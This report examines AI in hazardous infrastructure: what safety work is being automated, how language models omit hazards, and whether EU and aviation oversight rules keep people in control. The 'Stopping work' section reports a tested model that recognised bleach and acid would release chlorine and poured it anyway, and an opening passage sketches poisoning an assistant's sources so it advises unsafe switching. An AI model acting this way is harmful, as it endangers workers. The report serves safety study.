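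AI could also give attackers a less visible way in. *SoK*, a review of security risks in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant reads manuals and incident records. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action to a tired operator. The recommendation would look like ordinary advice, so this operator would lack the visible warning that the Ukrainian operators had when they saw the cursor moving.

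It is hard to find published tests of current AI on plant or grid faults that are new to it. Thapa and colleagues describe a wider mismatch between security research and practice. The research often assumes controlled tests and transparent models, but companies that run infrastructure have incomplete data, old equipment and few opportunities to take a system out of service for testing.

A fair test would resemble the NASA experiment. Researchers would devise faults that neither the AI's developers nor the operators had seen, and give them to operators alone, to AI alone and to both together. They could run the AI thousands of times, which would reveal mistakes too rare to show up in a trial with six crews. But a simulator contains only the physics that its builders know about. A simulator built before 1988 could not have reproduced the Aloha accident, because its engineers would not have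 expected the cracks to join up.

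## Which safety functions are most exposed?

Surprising faults are a demanding test for AI, but companies are first giving it more routine work, such as drafting risk assessments. Whether this puts safety at risk depends on two kinds of exposure: uptake, meaning how likely a function is to pass from people to machines, and stakes, meaning how much harm would follow if people could no longer perform the function or check the machine's work.

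The degree to which a safety function is automated can be a poor guide to how much harm would follow if people forgot how to perform it. Machines have long disconnected short circuits, and little harm would follow if everyone forgot how, because nobody could do it fast enough anyway. Restoring a grid after a blackout still depends heavily on people, and a country whose engineers had forgotten how would be in serious trouble.

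The stakes depend partly on how long an error stays hidden. If a control loop at the gas plant fails ten times a year and an operator notices each failure within an hour, the plant lacks that protection for up to ten hours a year. A mistake in a risk assessment might happen only once in ten years, but if nobody finds it for five years, the plant lacks the affected protection half the time.

### What British companies use AI for

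The most useful count of AI uses comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) covers 247 uses in 14 sectors. An anonymous online survey in late 2024 supplied 150 of them, and HSE staff added the rest.

| Group | Share of uses | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
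| Safety management, such as risk assessments and incident analysis | 25.9% | 64 |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% | 52 |
| Monitoring of workers | 16.2% | 40 |
| Maintenance | 3.6% | 9 |
| Other | 33.2% | 82 |

The researchers also sorted the same uses into narrower categories. Writing safety documents was by far the largest, at 25.1%. Drone inspections made up 6.1%, training materials 5.3% and incident analysis 3.2%.

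The exact percentages deserve little weight. Companies chose whether to respond, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to do so. Software sorted the answers by comparing their wording with a description of each category. In a sample of 100, it was right for 84% with the broad groups and 87% with the narrow ones. The broad and narrow results are also inconsistent. Safety documents, training materials and incident analysis add up to about 83 uses, but the broad safety management group, which should contain all of them, has only 64. Maintenance would rise from 3.6% to almost 10% if it included the drone inspections.

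HSE's remit includes gas pipelines, offshore energy and logistics, but other regulators oversee the safety of railways, aviation and nuclear plants, so the survey is a poor guide to those sectors. It also gives the same weight to a tool that tidies up a form as to one that steers a quarry truck.

Even so, safety documents are probably the most exposed. Language models are well suited to writing, and a company can start using them without buying sensors. One company told HSE that it used GPT-4 to draft safety documents with more than 90% accuracy. It restricted the tool to low-risk tasks and had managers review the results, but planned to extend AI to inspections and work permits within three years.

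### Monitoring, diagnosis, shutdown and recovery

Machines already do most routine monitoring of pressures, voltages and train positions, and cameras now monitor people too. Chambers and colleagues list software that detects missing protective equipment, spills, tired drivers, and pedestrians who are too close to vehicles. People still notice what no sensor records, such as an odd noise from the pipework. A faulty sensor can often be detected because its readings conflict with another sensor's, but a blind spot in a camera's view creates no such conflict. False alarms are easier to notice, but too many may lead staff to ignore real ones.

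In diagnosis, software can filter alarms or rank likely causes, but operators usually still decide what is wrong. A wrong diagnosis often comes to light within minutes because the plant does not respond as expected, but the stakes are still high because operators may have only those minutes to act. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests AI advice for plant operators against the rules and models of a particular plant. So far it covers only two simple processes, a chemical reactor and a distillation column. It can detect advice that breaks a known rule, but it cannot show how a tired operator would respond to that advice.

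Fixed logic handles most of emergency shutdown, but people have to test it, and their ability to do so is the one most worth keeping. A failed shutdown system looks the same as a working one until someone tests it or an emergency occurs. If it fails λ times a year and technicians test it every T years, it is out of action about λT/2 of the time, because the average failure happens halfway between two tests. With one failure every 50 years and a test every year, this is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1%, the figure assumed for the gas plant. If the tests slip to every three years, it rises to 3%.

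Operators have begun to use AI for this function too. Some refuse lorries use cameras to stop the bin lift when a worker is in the danger zone, which adds a layer of protection. Elsewhere, AI continually adjusts the limits on how full a vessel may be, which could weaken a layer of protection if an alarm or shutdown depends on those limits.

Recovery is the least likely of these functions to be automated soon, because it often requires someone to drive to a site and repair or switch equipment by hand. Errors in recovery tend to be obvious, since the power stays off, but the Ukrainian attack showed that recovery can depend heavily on a few crews who know the manual controls.

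### Inspection and maintenance

Drones with cameras inspect bridges, cranes, flare stacks and offshore decks, and software checks the pictures for signs of failure. Other programs recommend when to service a machine. *How Safety Culture has to Change with AI* (SCSC Newsletter, 2025), a report on a seminar for safety engineers, describes a Royal Air Force speaker's examples from aircraft maintenance, including predicting when parts need attention and managing the supply of spares. People still reach awkward places, take equipment apart and do nearly all the repairs.

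Inspection software gets better feedback on its false alarms than on its misses. If it reports a crack that isn't there, a maintenance worker will find that the part is sound and can correct the record. Nobody checks a part after the software misses a crack, so the error stays hidden until another inspection or a failure.

Repeating an automated inspection helps less if the software tends to miss the same cracks each time. Suppose a crack takes four years to become dangerous, and software that misses 5% of cracks inspects the part every year. If the misses were independent, all four inspections would miss only about six cracks in a million. But software that misses a crack because a bracket shades it will probably miss it again next year from the same angle. In the worst case, all four inspections miss the same 5%. Human inspectors miss cracks too, but a different person standing in a different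 place is less likely to miss the same ones. A company loses that benefit if it sends people only to the parts that the software has flagged.

### How many hazards do language models miss?

Before building or changing a hazardous plant, engineers try to list everything that could go wrong. A common method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through the plant's drawings and considers, for each pipe and vessel, what would happen if flow were too high, too low, absent or reversed. The work is slow and produces a lot of text, so it is an obvious job for language models. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, notes that some vendors and consultants promise to cut the effort of safety certification by 60 to 80%.

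Tests of hazard recognition give an idea of what the models leave out. Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues had 17 safety experts and five models list the hazards in 16 photographs of construction work (*How Reliable Are Large Language Models?*). *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o on staged hazards, such as an unsecured gas cylinder.

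*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 real analyses from the car industry, all about a vehicle that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how badly people could be hurt and how easily someone could still avoid harm. A standard table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, or no safety level if ordinary quality control is enough. Wrongly giving a hazard no safety level is a kind of miss, because the model has described the hazard but rated it as needing only ordinary quality control.

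| Test | Models | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Construction photographs | Five older ones, including GPT-4o | 70% of 120 hazards |
| Staged hazards | GPT-4o | 1 of 19 hazards (5%) |
| Car hazards | Nine, from 2026 | 14.9% of hazards that needed a safety level, or 41.0% when asked to write out their reasoning first |

In the first two tests, GPT-4o missed 70% of the hazards in the photographs and 5% of the staged ones. Differences between the tests must therefore account for most of the gap, so a single miss rate quoted by a vendor mostly reflects the test used. The experts who examined the photographs had listed every hazard they could find, including noise, weather and pressure, which the models rarely mentioned. The staged hazards were more distinct, and the only one GPT-4o missed was a cylinder hidden behind another object. There were only 19 staged hazards, so its true miss rate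 on that test could be as high as 26%.

The car results are more relevant to current practice because the models are newer and the cases came from real projects. The models almost always identified who was at risk, but they often left out conditions that affect how an accident unfolds, such as a slippery road or poor visibility. In one case, the experts had described a car going downhill towards another vehicle 33 metres ahead, but the model described a straight road and left out the slope and the distance. Models also overrated hazards, as when one rated a level B hazard as D. Asking for written reasoning made the dangerous error more common, which is troubling because a reviewer would naturally ask for it.

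A draft can also look much better than it is. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), four older models wrote HAZOP worksheets from a plant drawing. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19 to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures, which people have to carry out.

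Hazards that arise from interactions between parts of a system are especially easy to overlook, as when an alarm and a shutdown system rely on the same transmitter. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini apply two methods designed to find such hazards. Both models failed to analyse the system as a whole.

Better tools can reduce the problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates four blanks for every control action, such as closing a valve. The model must describe how it would be unsafe to omit the action, take it, mistime it or continue it for the wrong length of time, or justify leaving a blank empty. It therefore cannot accidentally skip one of these cases for a listed action. However, the model also drafts the list of control actions, and the tool creates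 no blanks for an action missing from that list.

People miss many hazards as well. Chaudhary and colleagues cite research that found more than 40% of hazards on construction sites went unrecognised, and say that untrained people do about as badly as the models they tested. They also cite an experiment in which help from a language model improved hazard recognition during design by about 40%. A company with poor risk assessments may well get better ones from AI. The danger is greater for a company whose good engineers stop looking for hazards themselves.

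### A risk assessment that leaves out a hazard

Suppose the gas plant has to replace the outlet valve that stuck. The crew will close the valves on either side of it, vent the gas between them, check that the gauge reads zero and unbolt the faulty valve. It is January, and the gas has recently contained more water than usual. In cold pipework, water and gas can form an ice-like solid called a hydrate. If a plug of hydrate blocks the pipe between the gauge and the faulty valve, gas may remain behind the plug at up to 60 bar while the gauge reads zero. Loosening the bolts could then release the gas and fire the plug out of the pipe.

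A safety engineer gives a language model the job description, the drawings and ten earlier risk assessments, mostly for work done in summer. Two minutes later she has a tidy document listing 14 hazards, including fire, heavy lifting and escaping gas, but not hydrates. As with the missing slope in the car example, the model has identified the general accident but omitted a local condition that changes how it could happen.

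The engineer has an hour to review the document. She removes a reference to a safety standard that does not apply, a known fault of such tools according to Tetteh and colleagues, and replaces a vague instruction with a precise one. Both corrections are useful, but nothing in the document prompts her to think about hydrates.

Umair Siddique, an independent researcher, describes four ways an AI draft can narrow a review. The draft influences which kinds of hazard the engineer considers. Checking its entries takes time she could have spent looking for other hazards. If she does think of another hazard, she may doubt it because the AI did not list it. And managers who have watched AI produce a draft in minutes may give her less time.

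He illustrates the combined effect with a formula. Applied to a job with 20 hazards, his numbers work out roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 13 |
| Engineer alone | 17 |
| Engineer reviews the AI's draft | 13 to 14 |
| Engineer makes her own list, then asks the AI for gaps | 18 |

Siddique assumed the values behind these results rather than measuring them. In the third row, the engineer keeps only about a tenth of her usual ability to find the seven hazards that the AI missed, which seems too pessimistic. For instance, he assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of the time searching finds 30% as much, but the first hour of a search usually finds more than the last.

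But the warning does not need such a large effect. With the same starting figures, reviewing the draft is worse than working alone unless she keeps at least two-thirds of her ability. A better AI would also change the result. On Siddique's assumptions, reviewing a draft becomes as good as working alone once the AI finds about 84% of the hazards by itself. (He gives the threshold as 74%, but his formula yields 84%.)

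The engineer could ask a second AI model to check the draft. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such checkers on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers gave the faulty note a lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar pattern for smaller, older models checking lists of words. Two of them caught most of the wrong entries but only 10 to 15% of the missing ones. A larger model caught 37.5% of the missing entries but also proposed many additions that did not belong.

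The medical checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods detected only 37% of the notes with omissions. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) concludes that people still have to compare the output with its source to check for omissions. A valve replacement has no transcript of its hazards, so the list of hazards has to come from another source, such as incident records, a checklist or people who know the plant.

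People may be better than AI at noticing gaps. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as errors. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), 12 safety and security experts examined an AI-written assessment for forestry machines. Half said they would not trust it, citing missing information as well as inaccuracies. But the researchers had asked them to judge the document, and the engineer at the gas plant, who has to release a job by the afternoon, may check less carefully.

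**Approval.** The manager sees a complete form with 14 hazards, a control for each and an engineer's signature. A form produced by a day of careful thought could look the same. Rob Alexander, a safety researcher at the University of York, argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) that the value of a hazard analysis is the insight people gain while doing it, which nobody can judge from the document alone. An engineer who had worked through the job herself might have called the operators to ask what was in the gas.

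The crew follows the document correctly and gets a zero reading. An experienced worker may still notice frost on the pipe or less gas coming out of the vent than the pipe should have held. If nobody notices, the job will probably end safely anyway, because hydrate plugs are rare.

Suppose the company reuses the assessment for 40 similar jobs a year, and a plug forms in one job out of 200. A crew will meet a plug once every five years on average, and there is an 82% chance that the first year passes without one. Each uneventful job makes the assessment look more reliable. An engineer who copied last summer's assessment by hand could have left out the same hazard, but a company that uses one model at 50 sites may repeat the omission at all of them.

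### Learning from incidents and training people

Language models can read thousands of incident reports, which no investigator has time to do. Marsden and Steyer count this among the main benefits of AI for safety management. *HARNESS* (2025) describes a system that uses AI to forecast hazards in high-risk work for the US Department of Energy, with experts correcting its output. People still interview witnesses, work out why an incident happened and persuade the company to change.

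Generative AI is worse at finding patterns in text than at reading it. In *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025), it struggled to sort 800 safety recommendations from process plants into consistent categories or to find reliable trends in them.

The reports themselves are also incomplete. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes software that builds accident scenarios from American pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports. Such reports tend to cover events that someone noticed and survived, so catastrophes are under-represented. They also include few useful adaptations, because controllers seldom report what they regard as ordinary work. A company that draws a wrong conclusion from incident data spends money on the wrong problem and may never discover the mistake.

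Training materials are easier to check because an instructor can read them and see whether trainees can do the job afterwards. A less obvious risk arises when one model writes both the risk assessment and the course. If it leaves hydrates out of both, the crew replacing the valve will not have learned to look for frost, so their training will not help them notice the omission in the risk assessment.

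### Stopping work

Many hazardous workplaces allow anyone to stop a job that looks unsafe. Machines already stop work under conditions that designers can specify, such as when a worker is beside the bin lift. People also stop jobs when something seems wrong but breaks no rule, and they may have to defy a schedule or a manager.

*SayDo* (2026) describes tests of AI models in conversation and in control of simulated robots. In 55% of the unsafe robot episodes, the models mentioned the hazard before acting, and in 32% they never mentioned it. One model recognised that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, and poured it anyway. It reported afterwards, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out."

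These percentages describe only the unsafe episodes, so they do not show how often the models behaved safely. But they suggest a different weakness from the one in hazard analysis. The model with the bleach found the hazard but did not treat it as a reason to disobey an instruction. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models tested, mentioned the hazard in all but one of its unsafe episodes. Better hazard detection alone would therefore not make a model good at stopping work.

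People also carry on when they know they should stop, but the chlorine could kill a worker, which gives them a reason to refuse that a robot lacks. If a job goes ahead when it should have stopped, the mistake may be obvious within seconds, or it may never be noticed because nothing went wrong that day.

### Rating the functions

In the table below, ratings marked "data" are supported by counts of use, experiments or investigated accidents. The rest are judgements. The uptake ratings marked "data" also involve some judgement, because they assume that present use is a guide to future use.

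Hazard analysis and procedure writing are the most exposed. They are the only functions that rate high for both uptake and stakes without exception, and their errors can stay hidden for years. The high rating for stakes is a judgement, because nobody has measured how many accidents result from hazards that AI left out. Inspection comes next because it also rates high on both, although people will probably still do the repairs that go with it. Diagnosis could overtake inspection if companies start using AI advice widely in control rooms.

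| Function | Uptake: how likely to pass to machines | Stakes: harm if people lose the ability | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | High (data) | Medium (judgement) | Two readings disagree |
| Diagnosis | Medium (judgement) | High (data) | The plant responds unexpectedly |
| Emergency shutdown | High, and mostly complete (data) | Low for triggering it, high for testing it (judgement) | A test fails, or the real shutdown does |
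| Recovery | Low (judgement) | High (data) | Service does not return |
| Inspection and maintenance | High for inspection (data), low for repairs (judgement) | High (judgement) | A later inspection finds the defect, or the part fails |
| Hazard analysis and procedures | High (data) | High (judgement) | Someone spots the gap, or an accident happens |
| Learning from incidents | Medium (judgement) | Medium (judgement) | The same kind of accident happens again |
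| Training | Medium (data) | Medium (judgement) | Trainees cannot do the job |
| Stopping work | Low, except for conditions that designers can specify (judgement) | High (judgement) | Someone gets hurt or has a narrow escape |

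## Can rules and design keep human oversight effective?

Lawmakers and engineers use "human oversight" to mean an arrangement in which named people can understand, correct or stop an automated system, such as a robot about to pour bleach into acid because its instructions include that step. Oversight can work for tasks that leave people minutes to respond, provided someone has checked that they can. European law will require it for some AI in infrastructure from December 2027, but probably not for several of the tools that companies are most likely to buy.

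### Four conditions

An overseer needs information about what the system is doing, time to use it, the skill to judge the situation and act, and the authority to overrule the machine. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had about an hour to cut off demand, but no alarms to alert them to the need. Spain's operators knew the voltage was rising, but once the power stations began to disconnect, they had half a minute to respond. The crew of Air France 447 had not recently practiced flying by hand at high altitude.

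Operators can lack authority in practice even when their job description includes it. If an operator must justify every unnecessary shutdown to a manager, but nobody asks about the times she kept the plant running, she will hesitate to stop it even though she has the legal right to.

In *Understanding the human factor in applying AI*, the consultant Tyler (2025) describes similar updated guidance from the Energy Institute, a professional body. It recommends an interface that shows how the system is working, outputs that arrive no faster than people can monitor them, and regular training to prevent loss of skill. It also recommends that companies state explicitly what the AI may control and who holds final responsibility.

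An overseer who meets only three of the four conditions may still be useless. If each condition held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three (0.9⁴ = 0.66).

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some AI in infrastructure. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The developer must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the company using it to take, or both. Article 26 requires that company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

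| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's limits, watch for faults and interpret its output | How to show that an output is uncertain |
| Time | Overseers can intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | How many seconds or minutes they need |
| Skill | Overseers have training, and can stay aware of automation bias | Whether they can still do the job by hand |
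| Authority | Overseers can ignore, override or reverse an output | What happens to someone who does so wrongly |

The Act does more to give operators the authority to intervene than to ensure they have time to do so. A stop button works well for a warehouse robot, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, and an operator can press a button too late. The word "effectively" could be read to require enough time to intervene, though a developer and an inspector may well disagree about how much is enough.

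Making people aware of automation bias is also a modest goal, since Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that warning people about an automated aid changed their behaviour less than letting them see it fail. A company could meet the wording of the requirement with a slide in a training course, which would give little protection.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for an AI system that helps to run a power grid.

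### Which infrastructure AI the rules cover

Under the European Union's AI Act, AI in energy supply and road traffic is high-risk only if it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the Act's definition of that term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only efficiency, convenience or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

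The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, two months before that amendment. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system must meet three conditions to be classed as high-risk. Its developer must intend it as a safety component. It must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And the company using it must be one that its government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same program could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and exempt at a smaller one that lacks the designation.

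The draft also requires the component to protect the infrastructure directly. The European Commission gives dozens of examples. McCann FitzGerald's summary sorts many of them, but some pairs are hard to tell apart.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that analyses traffic flow but changes nothing |
| AI used as a pressure sensor in a water system | AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, if separate safety systems still work |
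| AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown | AI that warns a grid control room of a coming outage |

Both tools in the bottom row alert an operator to a possible problem with the grid. The Commission exempts the outage warning on the grounds that the tool is one precaution among several, it only adds to the operator's options, and a false warning would not cause an outage.

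The last reason does not account for missed warnings. The alarm software in Ohio did not cut off any customers either, but the lack of alarms misled the operators. A company that buys an outage predictor may gradually put less effort into looking for trouble in other ways. The amended definition might cover such a tool again, because it includes components whose failure would endanger people. That could depend on whether a regulator judges the tool by its intended purpose or by how much operators have come to rely on it.

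A language model that prepares risk assessments would probably fall outside the oversight duty as well, since the draft excludes systems that are merely supportive or informational. This is a large gap, because errors can stay hidden longest in hazard analysis. Other safety law still holds the company responsible for the assessment, but it does not require the model's developer to make omissions easier to find.

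The European Union mostly does not apply Article 14 directly to rail, aviation and road vehicles, because each already has its own product-safety law. It plans instead to write corresponding requirements into each industry's rules. For aviation, the 2026 amendment obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. This is a weaker obligation than applying the requirements, so the aviation regulator has room to adapt them.

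### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties for energy supply and road traffic were due to apply in August 2026. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

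The exemption covers a type and model of system, so it applies even to units that the developer has not yet sold. A private grid company could install a new unit in 2031 without meeting Article 14 if the model went on sale in 2027 and kept the same design. It is debatable whether retraining a system on new data changes its design, a question that matters to companies that retrain every year.

Technical standards are late too. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the others. A company designing a control room today therefore has no finished European standard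 for human oversight to follow.

The same amendment softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

### Aviation's levels of AI

EASA published its first proposed AI rules for aviation in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rules set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. They cover systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

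EASA grades AI by how much authority stays with the "end user", such as a pilot or controller. The 2024 edition of its concept paper, which sets out the agency's thinking before it writes rules, had six grades:

| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full |
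| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts within safeguards, and alerts the user if necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

A cockpit assistant called FOR-DEC AI, which EASA chose as a finalist in a competition, probably belongs at 1B. It organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the software's reasoning. That trace would give a crew information they could use to question the advice, but simulator trials are needed to test whether a tired crew would do so.

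In June 2026 EASA extended the concept paper to level 3, which it calls advanced automation. It said the human user of such systems may be remote or "not present during the operation". A remote user can meet the four conditions, but both the information and the ability to act depend on a data link. An absent user meets none of them while the system is running. People can still usefully set the system's limits beforehand and study its records afterwards, but nobody can correct a mistake as it happens, so a level 3B system has to be safe without an overseer, as a relief valve is.

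### Advice for industrial control systems

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on using AI with the computers that run pumps, breakers and valves. The agencies advise companies to understand the risks of AI, use it only where it has a clear advantage over simpler tools, test it, assign responsibility for it, keep people involved, and have a safe fallback if it fails.

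The agencies are more direct than the AI Act about what to avoid, advising that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the model could then mislead an operator but could not open a breaker directly.

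The guidance also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, a risk that Article 14 does not mention. But the guidance is voluntary, so a company can adopt its security advice, which fits existing budgets, and put off the expensive part, paying people to practise work that a machine normally does.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the public use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. They typically let an agency use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person can review or override it. Green also examined research on how people use such algorithms and found that people are bad at the kind of review these policies rely on. They follow wrong advice,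 and when they override the algorithm, they often reject good advice.

If that is so, oversight removes little of the risk, yet it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt an algorithm that it could not otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame and becomes Elish's moral crumple zone. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the case and reject the algorithm.

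People in industry have noticed the same problem. Jan Tore Ludvigsen heads organisational safety and human factors at the Norwegian energy company Equinor. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *AI on human terms*, he supports the EU's oversight requirement but objects to suppliers who claim that a product is fit for safety-critical work as long as a person monitors it. He argues that this shifts responsibility to the user, even though people get bored and are poor at monitoring. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

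The EU's draft guidelines partly address Green's concern. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the guidelines, so a developer cannot escape the rules by adding a reviewer. But some of the grid examples weaken this principle. The Commission exempts one anomaly-detection tool partly because a human operator checks what it flags. That is a poor reason for an exemption if operators are bad at checking, as Green would expect.

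Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge may never learn that a decision was wrong, whereas a plant operator often sees the pressure respond within minutes. Operators also train on simulators, where a company can test their oversight directly. His objection is therefore weaker for control rooms than for courts, but it applies fully to a manager who signs AI-written risk assessments.

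### Testing the overseer

The reply to Green is that oversight can work if companies limit it to suitable tasks and test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to test it under the AI Act. A checklist is cheap, but it may show only that a stop button exists, not that anyone would press it in time. Tests with people are more convincing, but they cost more, and their results may not hold for another site or a later version of the software.

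Ludvigsen describes such a test at Equinor, of an AI assistant meant for a control room. When operators tried it in a simulator, its decisions were not reliable enough, and the company dropped the project. It is encouraging that the test stopped a weak product before it reached a plant. The test is weaker evidence about oversight, because Ludvigsen gives no figures and does not say how often the operators caught the assistant's mistakes.

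To test oversight, trainers could slip a wrong recommendation into simulator sessions and record whether the operator rejects it. If operators rejected 29 in a row, the company could be 95% confident that they catch at least nine out of ten (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Showing that they catch at least 99 out of 100 would take 299 in a row. A company with one simulator can manage 29 tests if it uses many operators who don't know which sessions contain an error, but it may not be able to manage 299. This is a reason not to rely on oversight where a single missed error would be catastrophic.

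*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Habli, Preston and Sujan, 2025) draws on 22 demonstration projects and concludes that safety assurance has to cover the interactions between AI and the rest of the work. Testing the software alone would therefore not be enough. An autonomous ship, for example, also depends on ports, maintenance and navigation services, and hazards can arise from their interactions even if each performs well by itself.

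As for which tasks are suitable, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four arrangements:

| Task | Person's role |
|---|---|
| Balancing a grid within milliseconds | None during operation |
| Predictive maintenance and steady running | Watches, and can override |
| Restoring service after a failure | Must approve each important action |
| Crises and disaster recovery | Sets the goals and limits within which AI works |

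Most of this is reasonable, and it does not ask people to supervise events they cannot see in time. The second row is doubtful because people are worst at watching a stable system that rarely needs help, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found. The arrangement may be acceptable for maintenance forecasts, since there are usually days to correct a wrong one, but a hazardous plant in steady operation needs some safeguard besides a person watching.

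### Limits that the AI cannot change

One such safeguard is a fixed limit outside the AI, such as the gas plant rule described earlier that blocked any pressure setting above 62 bar. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls.

Fixed limits can preserve the time an operator has to respond to an alarm. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises by half a bar a minute. The alarm sounds at 66 bar and the automatic shutdown acts at 70, so the operator has eight minutes. Now suppose an AI system that adjusts alarm settings raises this one to 69 bar after several false alarms. There will be fewer false alarms, but the operator will have only two minutes to respond to a real one. A line of fixed logic that blocks any alarm setting above 66 bar prevents this, and a technician can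 test it in a few minutes.

Like any other layer of protection, a limit on the plant settings an AI can choose has to be independent to be worth much. If the AI or an attacker can edit the limit, it doesn't reliably constrain the AI. Such limits also cannot catch a harmful combination of settings that are each allowed. For example, a model might keep the pressure, temperature and flow within their limits and still bring the plant to a point where hydrates form.

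Limits of this kind have the best record of any design discussed here, though mostly with human operators. Britain's train-protection system brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast, and would do so even if software were driving. But crews can physically isolate the equipment, although the minister assured Parliament that drivers cannot switch it off. Rules forbid crews to isolate it without permission, yet in March 2015 a crew did so and their train then passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett.

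### Handing over a well in stages

Other designs are meant to make the handover from machine to person less abrupt. Researchers at NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, have worked on this for automated drilling, where simply stopping can be dangerous.

A drilling crew pumps heavy fluid, called mud, down the drill pipe and back up around it. At the bottom of the well, the mud's pressure must stay above that of the gas in the rock, or gas flows in, and below the pressure at which the rock cracks. In a hypothetical well 3,000 metres deep, the gas is at 445 bar and the rock cracks at 465 bar. Mud with a density of 1,500 kilograms per cubic metre exerts 441 bar when it stands still (1,500 × 9.81 × 3,000 pascals). Friction from pumping adds 12 bar, which brings the pressure to a safe 453 bar during drilling. If the software switches off the pumps because of an unclear sensor reading, the friction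 disappears, the pressure falls to 441 bar, and gas starts to enter the well.

NORCE researcher Rodica Mihai recommends a method called Safe Mode Management. According to the regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), the method switches the system to a temporary safe state when something unexpected happens, rather than shutting it down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator at once. In the invented well, the software might stop drilling deeper but keep the pumps running and the pressure at 453 bar. It could then show which sensors disagree so that the driller can check them before taking over the pumps and valves.

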